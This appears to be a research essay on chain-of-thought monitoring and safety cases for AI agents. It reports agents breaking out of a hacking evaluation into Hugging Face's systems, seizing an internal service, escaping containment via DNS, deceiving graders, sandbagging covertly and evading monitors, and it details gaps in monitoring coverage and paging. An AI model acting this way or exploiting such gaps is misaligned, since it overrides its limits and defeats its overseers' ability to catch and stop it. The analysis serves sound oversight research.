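A developer can't simply put the high-recall monitor into production, because harmful runs are rare. Suppose a company handles 10 million runs a day, 10 of them harmful, and its monitor has 99% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If *b* is the share of runs that are harmful, *R* is recall and *F* is the false-positive rate, the share of alerts that are real is

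$$
\frac{bR}{bR + (1-b)F} = \frac{0.000001 \times 0.99}{0.000001 \times 0.99 + 0.999999 \times 0.001} \approx 0.1\%
$$

About 10 true alerts arrive each day among 10,000 false ones. At five minutes per alert, checking them all would take over 830 hours a day, or more than 100 reviewers working eight-hour shifts. The reviewers might also start to dismiss alerts too quickly after a few hundred false alarms.

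Raising the threshold reduces false positives but also lowers recall. Suppose the monitor's suspicion scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for harmless runs and one for harmful runs. Suppose also that the monitor catches 99% of harmful runs at a false-positive rate of 5%, the rate METR used in its experiment. These assumptions determine its recall at any stricter threshold.

| False-positive rate | False alerts per day | Recall |
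|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500,000 | 99% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 81% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 60% |
| 0.0001% | 10 | 22% |

Real scores won't follow bell curves exactly, especially at the extremes that determine the bottom rows. Still, the example shows how a monitor could pass a stress test with 99% recall, then catch only a fifth of the same sabotage once the company had reduced false alarms to ten a day. A test result should therefore include the threshold used, and a safety case should use recall at the production threshold.

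The few published figures suggest that the alert thresholds used in deployment are strict. According to Blockchain News' *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (2026), OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents analysed tens of millions of runs in its first five months. About 1,000 triggered a moderate alert that needed human review, many of them because of deliberate testing, and none triggered the highest level. That is about seven alerts a day, and at most about one run in 10,000. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, 20 million runs would have produced 20,000 false alerts. The low number of actual alerts could mean that the monitor was precise, that it missed a lot, or both.

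OpenAI now checks traffic in stages, so that only a small share reaches the expensive ones. Diario TI describes four stages. First, classifiers that read the model's internal activations pick out suspicious traffic. Second, a language model reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. Third, an investigating agent can read the whole history and run code. Fourth, for sensitive workloads, an automated investigation compares the transcript with network logs before it alerts a person.

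Staging eases the trade-off because the later stages have more evidence. Suppose an investigator passes on 95% of the true alerts in the first example and 1% of the false ones. Staff would then see a manageable number of alerts a day, about 9.4 true and 100 false, and overall recall would still be 94%. This estimate assumes that the investigator's mistakes are unrelated to the reviewer's, but an agent that made its sabotage look like legitimate work might mislead both.

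The first stage can also drop a harmful run before any language model reads it, and a stress test that starts at the reviewer doesn't count these misses. OpenAI is still evaluating whether its classifiers detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the traffic they don't flag. If the classifiers missed one harmful run a day, the sample would include one about every 20 days. This hardly improves recall, but it lets the company estimate what the classifiers miss.

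False alarms also affect who responds to alerts and when. According to Diario TI, only alerts from frontier training can page someone at any hour. For most other traffic, OpenAI pages people only during working hours, and it has switched paging off for internal use of Codex, its coding tool. OAI-repo Sabotage v2 is based on employees' Codex sessions and measures whether Astra can avoid triggering a page to the security team. By OpenAI's October account, then, an alert in the setting that the test reproduces would page nobody, whatever priority the monitor assigned.

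For outside customers, the system doesn't routinely send cases to human reviewers at OpenAI. It can pause a conversation, and business customers can receive the alerts themselves. A company running the coding agent on Astra would have to supply its own responders, and OpenAI's published results don't cover how quickly those responders would act.

### Missing reasoning summaries

OpenAI's monitors can read Astra's raw chain of thought. Most outsiders get a summary at best, and UK AISI found that these summaries were often missing, with up to 80% absent on long simulated cyber runs. UK AISI had intended to use the summaries for monitoring during its cyber evaluations, and it warns that such gaps could undermine summary-based monitoring if they persist in deployment.

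Missing summaries weaken a monitor most when the agent rarely mentions its plan. If 80% of summaries are missing at random, a plan that the agent mentions in only one step has a 20% chance of appearing in what the monitor reads. With three mentions the chance is 49%, and with ten it is 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Astra may mention its plans rarely, because it tends to leave out incriminating information.

The gaps may not be random either. UK AISI found the worst of them on long runs, where a complicated plan would most likely unfold. When a summary is missing, an outside monitor also can't tell whether the interface failed to pass on the agent's reasoning or the chain of thought was empty, as Astra's sometimes is. If the monitor treated every gap as suspicious, it would flag most steps of the worst-affected runs.

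A safety case that relies on summaries of the model's reasoning needs to report the share of deployment steps that have a summary and the monitor's recall when it reads summaries, neither of which a test on raw reasoning supplies. Recall has to be measured on summaries because the model that writes them may shorten or soften the sentence that would alert the monitor. If most steps have no summary, the developer should use the monitor's recall from actions alone.

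### What was running during the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find solutions to their tasks. OpenAI's documents show that no CoT monitor was monitoring those agents, so the incident is not an example of a monitor failing to catch a model.

OpenAI did have such monitors. In March, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) described one that read internal coding agents' reasoning and tool use after each session. According to OpenAI's August technical report on the incident, the company had historically focused CoT monitoring on internal coding rather than research workloads. Diario TI reports that OpenAI acknowledged in the October post that its misalignment monitors were not active in the cyber evaluations where the incident began.

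Ordinary security and infrastructure monitoring was running, and it did raise alerts.

| Date | What triggered the alert | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Agents scanned the research network | Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym, and on-call responders advised that the evaluation need not stop |
| 5 July | An internal software service had failed under heavy agent activity | Staff found that agents had taken control of the service, shut it down and changed its access rules. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July |
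| 19 July | Agents made unusual calls to identity systems | Staff stopped the evaluation and linked it to Hugging Face the next day |

The break-in took place between 11 and 13 July, after the second alert and before the third. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible.

The failure therefore had more to do with the conditions of deployment than with obfuscation. OpenAI later used chains of thought to reconstruct how the behaviour had developed in training, and found that they were highly explicit about the models' attempts to deceive automated graders. Such text would probably have been very useful to a monitor. But an excellent stress test result would have made no difference in July, because the monitor it applied to would have been running elsewhere.

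One way to include this in the earlier formula is to add the share *c* of traffic that the monitor actually reads. If harmful plans are spread evenly over the traffic, the chance that a plan gets through becomes

$$
m' = 1 - c(1 - m)
$$

In the cyber evaluations *c* was 0, so every plan would have got through however good the monitor was. Smaller gaps matter too. METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's internal monitoring for three weeks from 21 July, before the company expanded it. According to Diario TI, they found that about 10% of the Codex traffic OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July. With *c* = 0.90, the invented value of *m* from earlier rises from 11.4% to about 20.2%. An agent that knew where the gap was would get plans through much more often.

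METR and Redwood Research call their exercise a pilot, and OpenAI could remove from their summary any information it considered confidential. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the weaknesses they found and is still working on one.

The alert of 27 June shows that detection isn't enough either. Staff saw the activity and correctly identified its source, but did not stop it. After the alert of 5 July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand why it mattered that the agents were communicating with one another. Recall was not the problem on either date, and a stress test that counts every flag as a success would have counted both alerts as successes.

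### The replay and the DNS case

OpenAI has since replayed the recorded activity with its new monitors running to test whether its expanded system would have caught the agents. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* quotes the company as believing this would have given responders time to interrupt the activity. An outside commentary, *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, argues that reasonable monitoring, including what OpenAI already ran on production traffic, would have caught the agents.

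The result is plausible, since the actions were flagrant and took place over days. But a replay is weaker evidence than a prospective test, in which the developer finalizes the monitor before anyone knows what the agents will do. OpenAI expanded this system after studying the incident and uses recorded incidents to evaluate its monitors, and a monitor can be expected to do well on a case its builders had in mind.

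The recorded agents also couldn't respond to knowledge of a monitor by writing less, as Astra did in the honeypot test. A replay of one incident doesn't show how many false alerts the system would have raised elsewhere that day, which affects whether staff would have taken the real one seriously. OpenAI carried out the reconstruction itself, and nobody has published an independent check of it.

Most importantly, the replay goes only as far as the alert. The conclusion that the break-in would not have happened assumes that responders would have acted, but in June they had a warning and let the evaluation continue. Since then, OpenAI has introduced the 30-minute limit on reviewing alerts described earlier, and it is working on a safeguard that would automatically pause the activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within that time.

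How soon someone sees an alert also depends on when it is raised. In the August report, the most severe alerts page someone at any time of day, but in the October account only those from frontier training do. If evaluations now fall under the working-hours rule, an alert on the night of Thursday 9 July, when agents left the sandbox and reached the internet, would have waited until Friday morning. That would still have left time before the break-in on Saturday. An alert at six on a Friday evening could wait 63 hours, until nine on Monday.

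A case from September is better evidence, because the monitors caught it while it was happening. During a training run, a model used DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, to reach the internet from an environment that OpenAI meant to isolate. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. Business Today reports that the training run was still under way at that point. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning of its frontier models while it strengthened containment, and The Tribune reports that training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days.

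In this case, the monitor, the alert and the responders all worked together on behaviour that nobody had staged. But it is only one case, and it can't be used to estimate recall, because any similar escapes that the monitors missed would not be in the record. The case also came from frontier training, the workload with round-the-clock paging, and the model had already reached the internet when the flag arrived.

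OpenAI's monitors run alongside training instead of holding up each action for approval, so some delay is unavoidable. A stress test that shows the monitor a finished run can't measure this delay. To support the response premise, researchers would have to feed the monitor each step as it happens and record whether the flag comes before the harmful step.

### When a result expires

Changes to the model, the monitor or the setting don't all have the same effect on an earlier pass.

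| Change | Effect on the earlier result |
|---|---|
| A new model, or further training of the current one | Void. Researchers have to run the stress test again |
| New tools or permissions, longer sessions, or a lower reasoning effort | Void for any plan that the change makes possible or easier |
| A different monitor model or prompt, a narrower scope, a higher threshold, or summaries in place of raw reasoning | Recall is void |
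| A lower threshold on an otherwise unchanged monitor | Recall still holds as a minimum, but the false-positive rate does not |
| Fewer responders, or shorter paging hours | Recall holds, but the claim about response time does not |
| The agent gains access to the monitor's instructions, or someone finds a reliable way past the monitor | Void |

Further training belongs in the top row even if it seems unrelated to monitoring, as it did when Yong and colleagues retrained a small model.

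When only the monitor changes, the developer can keep the runs from the old stress test and score the new monitor on them. This saves the expense of new runs and will expose a monitor that is clearly worse. But it shares a weakness with the Hugging Face replay, because the agent in the stored runs was trying to evade the old monitor. If the old monitor read only the chain of thought, the agent had no reason to disguise its actions, and a new monitor that reads actions will look better than it is. If the new monitor scores well on the stored runs, the developer should therefore test it on a smaller set of fresh runs in which the agent knows which monitor it faces.

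Changes of setting are easier to overlook because the model's name stays the same. On 29 September, less than four weeks after publishing the Astra system card, OpenAI added an appendix about dots, always-on agents powered by Astra. A stress test passed in hour-long coding sessions would not automatically cover an agent whose session never ends, even with the same weights and monitor.

Some changes are unintended, such as the gap in the monitoring of Codex traffic. The company running the coding agent could look for these by regularly sending recorded sabotage runs through its live monitoring system. If 10% of traffic went unreviewed at random, 50 such runs would have a 99.5% chance of including at least one that the monitor never read (1 − 0.9⁵⁰). OpenAI's incident report describes a similar plan, to add automated probes that regularly check whether its controls work. Such probes can show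 that a monitor is running and that its alerts reach someone, but they can't show that it would still catch an agent that has learned to behave differently from the recordings.

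## What a safety case can claim after mixed results

A developer may also get a bad result that is up to date. Suppose the coding agent gets past a CoT-only monitor in 30 of 200 successful sabotage runs, while a full-context monitor catches all 200. The developer then has to revise the main claim, but the safety case as a whole doesn't fail, because the two monitors support different parts of it.

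### How a failed test changes the argument

A failed stress test can disprove a premise of the safety case. If the agent switched off logging without writing anything in its chain of thought, then that act doesn't require written reasoning that a monitor could catch, and passing later tests won't change this for the same model.

After a failure, the developer can also narrow the claim, for example to say only that the monitor catches sabotage that takes long reasoning. This is legitimate if there was a reason to expect the difference, but it is easy to abuse. Suppose a monitor misses 5% of runs on every kind of side task, and researchers try ten kinds with ten runs each. Each kind has a 60% chance of showing no misses (0.95¹⁰), so about six of the ten will have no misses by chance. A developer who dropped the other four could report a flawless monitor without having found any real difference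 between the tasks, so the narrower claim needs to be tested on new runs.

Finally, the developer can rely more on another safeguard, provided it is strong enough. Suppose none of the tested kinds of plan needed revealing reasoning, so that *n* in the earlier formula was 1. If the monitor still missed 30% of such plans from their actions, the chance that a harmful plan gets through would rise from 11.4% to about 35%. To bring that chance back to 11.4%, the monitor could miss no more than 4.8% of them from their actions. The developer would have to show this in a new stress test, where the agent knows that the monitor reads its actions and tries to disguise them.

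| Result | Premise it damages | Claim that survives |
|---|---|---|
| The agent evades the monitor with little or no CoT | Necessity | A full-context monitor catches acts that are incriminating in themselves |
| The agent sandbags covertly | Best effort | Failed tests still count, and so does any ability the agent has shown |
| The text is partly unreadable | No encoded reasoning | The monitor works on the text it can read, which limits its recall |
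| The production system misses cases or ranks them too low | Recall and response in time | The record may contain enough evidence for a stricter monitor, at the cost of more false alarms |

Covert sandbagging weakens a safety case most broadly because it affects many tests besides those of monitoring. Any finding that a model can't do something depends on evidence that the model tried. This includes the reported finding that Astra falls short of OpenAI's High threshold for AI self-improvement.

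### Why OpenAI released Astra

OpenAI published Astra's poor monitorability results on the day it released the model. Its reasoning, set out in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) and in the system card, goes roughly like this:

1. Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions. For a release on this scale, alignment is the main safeguard.
2. A full-context monitor covers all of Astra's tool-using work, including work for outside customers, as an additional layer of protection.
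3. Astra's evasion has so far appeared mostly when OpenAI told it to evade, and the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little written reasoning.
4. OpenAI will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit, unless it has new ways to show that alignment generalises, meaning that it holds in situations unlike those in training.

In Clymer and colleagues' terms, this is mainly a trustworthiness argument, supported by a control argument. Releasing a model that failed some monitoring tests is consistent with that argument. A company whose case depended on CoT monitoring would have had to withhold the model or find another argument.

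The third step adds less than it seems to. A monitor matters most if alignment has failed, and a misaligned model would have its own reasons to hide. Astra evades mostly when instructed to, which is evidence about its inclinations, so the third step relies on the first. The honeypot test is also an exception to this pattern, because Astra wrote less as soon as it learned of the monitor.

The second step isn't independent of the first either. OpenAI values monitoring here mainly because it shows how the model misbehaves, which helps the company improve alignment. If the alignment claim were wrong, monitoring is one of the main ways OpenAI would find out.

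### Alignment evidence that comes from the chain of thought

This leads to a circularity objection. If a developer judges alignment partly by reading the chain of thought, a model that reveals less there will look better aligned whether or not it is. How much this matters for Astra depends on where each finding comes from.

| What OpenAI measured | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
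| Attempts to get around a blocked command | 5% | 0% | Behaviour |
| Attempts to get around a warning or access error | 64% | 19% | Behaviour |
| Attacks on a decoy service | 55.4% | 0% | Behaviour |
| Unintended outcomes in workplace software | 18.8% | 3.4% | Behaviour |
| Obeying improper instructions on a message board | 52% | 0% | Behaviour |
| Speculating about other agents and contacting them | 43% | Under 4% | CoT |
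| Serious flags in simulated coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% | Mainly CoT |
| Reasoning about grading or monitoring | Varies by test | Varies by test | CoT |

Most of the improvement is in behaviour. OpenAI built the blocked-command and warning tests after Astra's training had finished, so Astra can't have trained on them. It also made false or misleading claims about its coding work about a quarter as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, and graders can check such claims against what the model did. The objection therefore doesn't defeat the alignment claim as a whole.

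It applies more strongly to the coding simulation, the evidence closest to ordinary use. OpenAI says it judged misalignment there from the chain of thought. Astra received 34 serious flags in 54,218 tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. Ignoring false flags, the two models would have misbehaved equally often if the monitor's recall on Astra were 34/73, or 47%, of its recall on GPT-5.6 Sol. This would be the case, for example, if the monitor caught 90% of GPT-5.6 Sol's serious misbehaviour and 42% of Astra's.

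A drop that large seems unlikely. No one told Astra to hide anything in these tasks, and OpenAI's examples of serious cases, such as extracting a service's credentials, leave traces in the commands. The difference in milder flags is less secure. These flags appeared in 13.62% of Astra's tasks and 19.46% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, so a fall in recall from 90% to 63% would explain the whole difference. Many of them concern problems such as overstated confidence, where the reasoning may be the best evidence that the model had information contradicting what it said.

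The simulation also produced no flags at the highest severity, which OpenAI reserves for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. This result depends heavily on the chain of thought, because a single action rarely reveals the plan behind it. OpenAI says that only false alarms and synthetic tests of the monitor have ever triggered flags at this severity.

One way to check for circularity is to score the same 54,218 tasks with an action-only monitor. In OpenAI's tests, Astra was easier on average to monitor from its actions than GPT-5.6 Sol. If that also held for coding work, any bias would raise Astra's flag rate relative to Sol's, so a similar drop in flags would be good evidence that Astra's behaviour had improved.

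Even the behavioural tests depend partly on the chain of thought, which OpenAI uses to check whether Astra behaved well only because it recognised a test. Another model searches the reasoning for "metagaming", thinking about how one will be graded, rewarded or monitored, but it can find only what Astra wrote down.

OpenAI revised the card on 9 September, six days after the release, and addressed part of this problem. The company now stresses that it measures metagaming only when the model verbalises it in the chain of thought. It also distinguishes "oversight gaming", in which the model acts on such reasoning in a way that undermines what the evaluation is meant to measure. It removed a plot comparing metrics and added examples of flagged reasoning.

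The other revisions that day concerned the alignment results. OpenAI identified which tests it had built after training. It explained that no training environment targeted the decoy test, but that training did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions on other tasks. It also said that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings, and that readers should weigh the results together with the remaining failures, evaluation awareness and the limits of monitoring. These qualifications are substantial, but they don't change the release argument.

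The same difficulty arises when the model behaves badly. In UK AISI's simulated hacking challenges, Astra often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated. If it attacks only when it correctly believes this, the attacks are much weaker evidence of how it would behave in real settings. But UK AISI notes that models from other developers had wrongly described parts of real environments as simulated before acting out of scope. A developer who doubts how well stated reasoning reflects the model's motives can't use that reasoning to excuse an attack.

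### How far confidence should fall

OpenAI treats the loss of confidence mostly as a future possibility. If later generations show similar declines, it expects that it would soon have "significantly reduced confidence" in detecting many forms of misaligned behaviour with its current systems.

Tomek Korbak, who was still at OpenAI when Astra came out, was more worried. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes him as calling CoT monitoring a core part of the company's strategy against misalignment, with "no good substitute now". This is compatible with treating alignment as the main safeguard, but the lack of a substitute makes the decline more serious. Korbak also said the company would investigate the decline and try to reverse it.

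Some outside critics go further and argue that confidence should have fallen already. They are clearly right about sandbagging, because OpenAI itself says it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra doing it covertly. They also have a point about full-context monitoring, which OpenAI uses in production and which did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths. Their argument is weakest for flagrant acts, such as the honeypot attacks, which full-context monitors still caught every time. A developer should now be less confident that a monitor would flag deliberately poor work by the coding agent on a security review, but about as confident as before that it would flag an obviously destructive command.

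### Dependence between layers

Developers often answer a weakness in one monitor by adding another. How much this helps depends on whether the two miss the same runs. If either monitor can raise an alert, a plan gets through only when both miss it:

$$
P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{first misses}) \times P(\text{second misses} \mid \text{first misses})
$$

Suppose each of two monitors misses 5% of harmful runs. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of those runs. But if the second monitor misses 60% of what the first misses, both miss 0.05 × 0.60 = 3%. Out of 10,000 harmful runs, 300 would get past both monitors instead of 25.

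The two monitors' failures are likely to be highly dependent if both read the same chain of thought, and more so if both run on the same model. An agent that leaves its plan out of the chain of thought hides it from both. A monitor that reads only network logs might perform worse on its own but add more protection than a second chain-of-thought monitor.

Measuring the dependence takes a lot of data, because only the runs that the first monitor misses are informative. In 1,000 successful sabotage runs, it would miss about 50. If the second monitor missed 30 of those, its estimated miss rate on them would be 60%, with a 95% margin of error of roughly 14 percentage points. The joint miss rate would then be between about 2.3% and 3.7%. With 100 runs, the first monitor would miss only about five, so the developer should assume that the second monitor adds little.

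The calculation changes when one monitor filters what the next one receives. OpenAI's staged system works this way for most traffic. The AI reviewer receives only what the activation classifiers, or probes, flag, plus a random 5% of the rest. Apart from that sample, a plan gets through if *either* stage misses it. If each stage misses 5% independently, the system misses 9.75%, almost twice the reviewer's rate alone. Dependence lowers the total here. If the reviewer misses 60% of what the probes miss, the system misses 5% + 5% − 3% = 7%. The random sample lowers these figures only slightly.

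Screening saves money, and the probes' actual miss rate may be much lower than 5%. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that OpenAI sets the probes to be sensitive, and that internal coding traffic and frontier reinforcement learning skip them and go straight to the reviewer. If a safety case only lists four layers of monitoring, its readers can't tell whether the miss rates multiply or add.

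Alignment and monitoring can also fail together. Suppose a developer believes its model has a 1% chance of being misaligned and its monitor misses 5% of attempts. Multiplying these gives a 0.05% chance that the model is misaligned and gets a given attempt past the monitor. But a misaligned model that passed the alignment tests may have passed because it is good at hiding. If the monitor would miss 60% of that model's attempts, the chance is 0.6%.

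### What could replace the chain of thought

OpenAI is working on several alternatives. Each would repair a different part of the argument, and each comes with a premise of its own.

| Proposal | Premise it could repair or replace | What the developer would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Activation monitoring | Necessity and no encoded reasoning | Harmful plans leave a recognisable trace in the model's internal activity |
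| Confessions, in which a model reports its own misconduct | Recall, where the reasoning leaves something out | The model reports what it chose to hide |
| Training that encourages monitorable reasoning | Recall, and in part no encoded reasoning | The model doesn't learn to write for the monitor |
| Defences against harm that needs no CoT | Necessity, for the acts they block | The agent can't get around them |

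Activation monitoring is the most promising of these for Astra's weaknesses, because an agent that writes nothing still has to compute its next action. It could also help detect sandbagging, if a model's internal activity is different when it withholds an answer than when it doesn't have one. But the classifiers have to recognise kinds of misbehaviour that weren't in their training examples, and in October OpenAI was still evaluating whether they could. A model might also be able to alter its internal activity, so these monitors need stress tests too.

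How a company uses the probes matters as much as how good they are. If the probes correctly flag a plan that the coding agent never wrote down, OpenAI's system sends the flag to the AI reviewer, which may find nothing wrong in the text or commands and dismiss it. Probes used this way make monitoring cheaper, but they don't replace the necessity premise. They could replace it only if a strong signal triggered an investigation or a pause even when the text looked innocent.

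Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's system of activation classifiers and automated investigators already adds an estimated 20% to the compute used for the inference it monitors.

Confessions require comparatively few resources, but they help least in the most dangerous cases. They may work well on a model that cuts corners but reports it when asked. If a model deliberately hides its sandbagging, the same incentive could lead it to lie in the confession.

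### What the companies require of the evidence

On 28 September OpenAI published guidelines for the period before release. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, which the company calls an "aspirational north star" because it doubts that arguments about AI can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

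The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* describes several of the guidelines, four of which are relevant to the premises of a monitoring argument.

- A live monitor with high recall should look for misaligned actions (recall).
- An alert system should be able to page someone and automatically pause the run before it causes harm (response in time).
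- Automated graders should not see the chain of thought (no encoded reasoning).
- Developers should track whether models recognise tests, and set thresholds that block a run from continuing (best effort).

Automatic pausing could stop an agent much sooner. Under the August rules that Help Net Security describes, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, and the 30-minute review described earlier followed the alert. An agent could therefore keep working for an hour after the concern surfaced.

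The threshold for recognising tests could backfire if developers measure recognition by reading the chain of thought. A model that still notices tests but stops mentioning them will stay under the threshold as easily as one that stops noticing them. A developer that kept discarding versions over the threshold would be selecting partly for models that recognise tests without saying so.

The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment, while OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) covers both. The company now evaluates monitorability during training as well as before deployment, and a model needs a safety review before moving to each new stage. OpenAI relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when alignment is less certain, and more on alignment and system-level controls in deployment.

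An obfuscation test on the finished model comes after training, the stage in which the monitor mattered most. Astra's control over its reasoning grew during reinforcement learning, so a pass early in training may not hold by the end. A safety case for a training run would need tests at several points, each passed with enough margin to cover the growth in control before the next test.

Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos Preview combines mixed results with an account of what may have gone wrong in training. The model succeeded undetected in about 3.8% of SHADE-Arena runs with long chains of thought, which supports a claim that concealment usually fails, but not that the model is incapable of it. Google DeepMind planned to fall back on CoT monitoring once its inability argument failed, but Astra's results suggest that this monitoring may be weaker by the time a developer needs it.

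OpenAI has promised a limit of its own, but the system card doesn't attach a number to it and says only that the company planned to share more about its approach in the coming months. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed that all leading developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing successive capability thresholds. It proposed that the criteria for the first threshold focus on monitorability, but gave no required score. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the proposal builds on a 22 November essay by Jakub Pachocki, who wanted developers to agree on the monitoring improvements needed before each threshold. At the end of November, OpenAI still seems to have been arguing for an industry standard and had not announced its own limit.

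The September promise concerns how much worse OpenAI's monitoring may get, while the November proposal concerns what any developer must show before building something more capable. The proposal addresses a worry raised by Micah Carroll, who leads OpenAI's preparedness work on recursive self-improvement. When Astra came out, he called for shared bounds on monitorability to avoid a race to the bottom, according to The Stack.

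The promise also has an exception that lets OpenAI go past the limit if it finds new ways to show that alignment generalises. This is reasonable if the new evidence is independent of the chain of thought, but it would bring back the circularity if the evidence came from another model reading the same reasoning.

A usable limit would name the test, the monitor, the false-positive rate, the minimum score and what happens if a model falls short. The coding agent's developer might require a full-context monitor to catch at least 95% of successful sabotage by an agent instructed to hide it, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and remove the agent's administrator rights if the monitor catches less. The minimum score should also be absolute. If recall were allowed to drop by a tenth with each new model, it could fall from 95% to 56% after five generations (0.95 × 0.9⁵).
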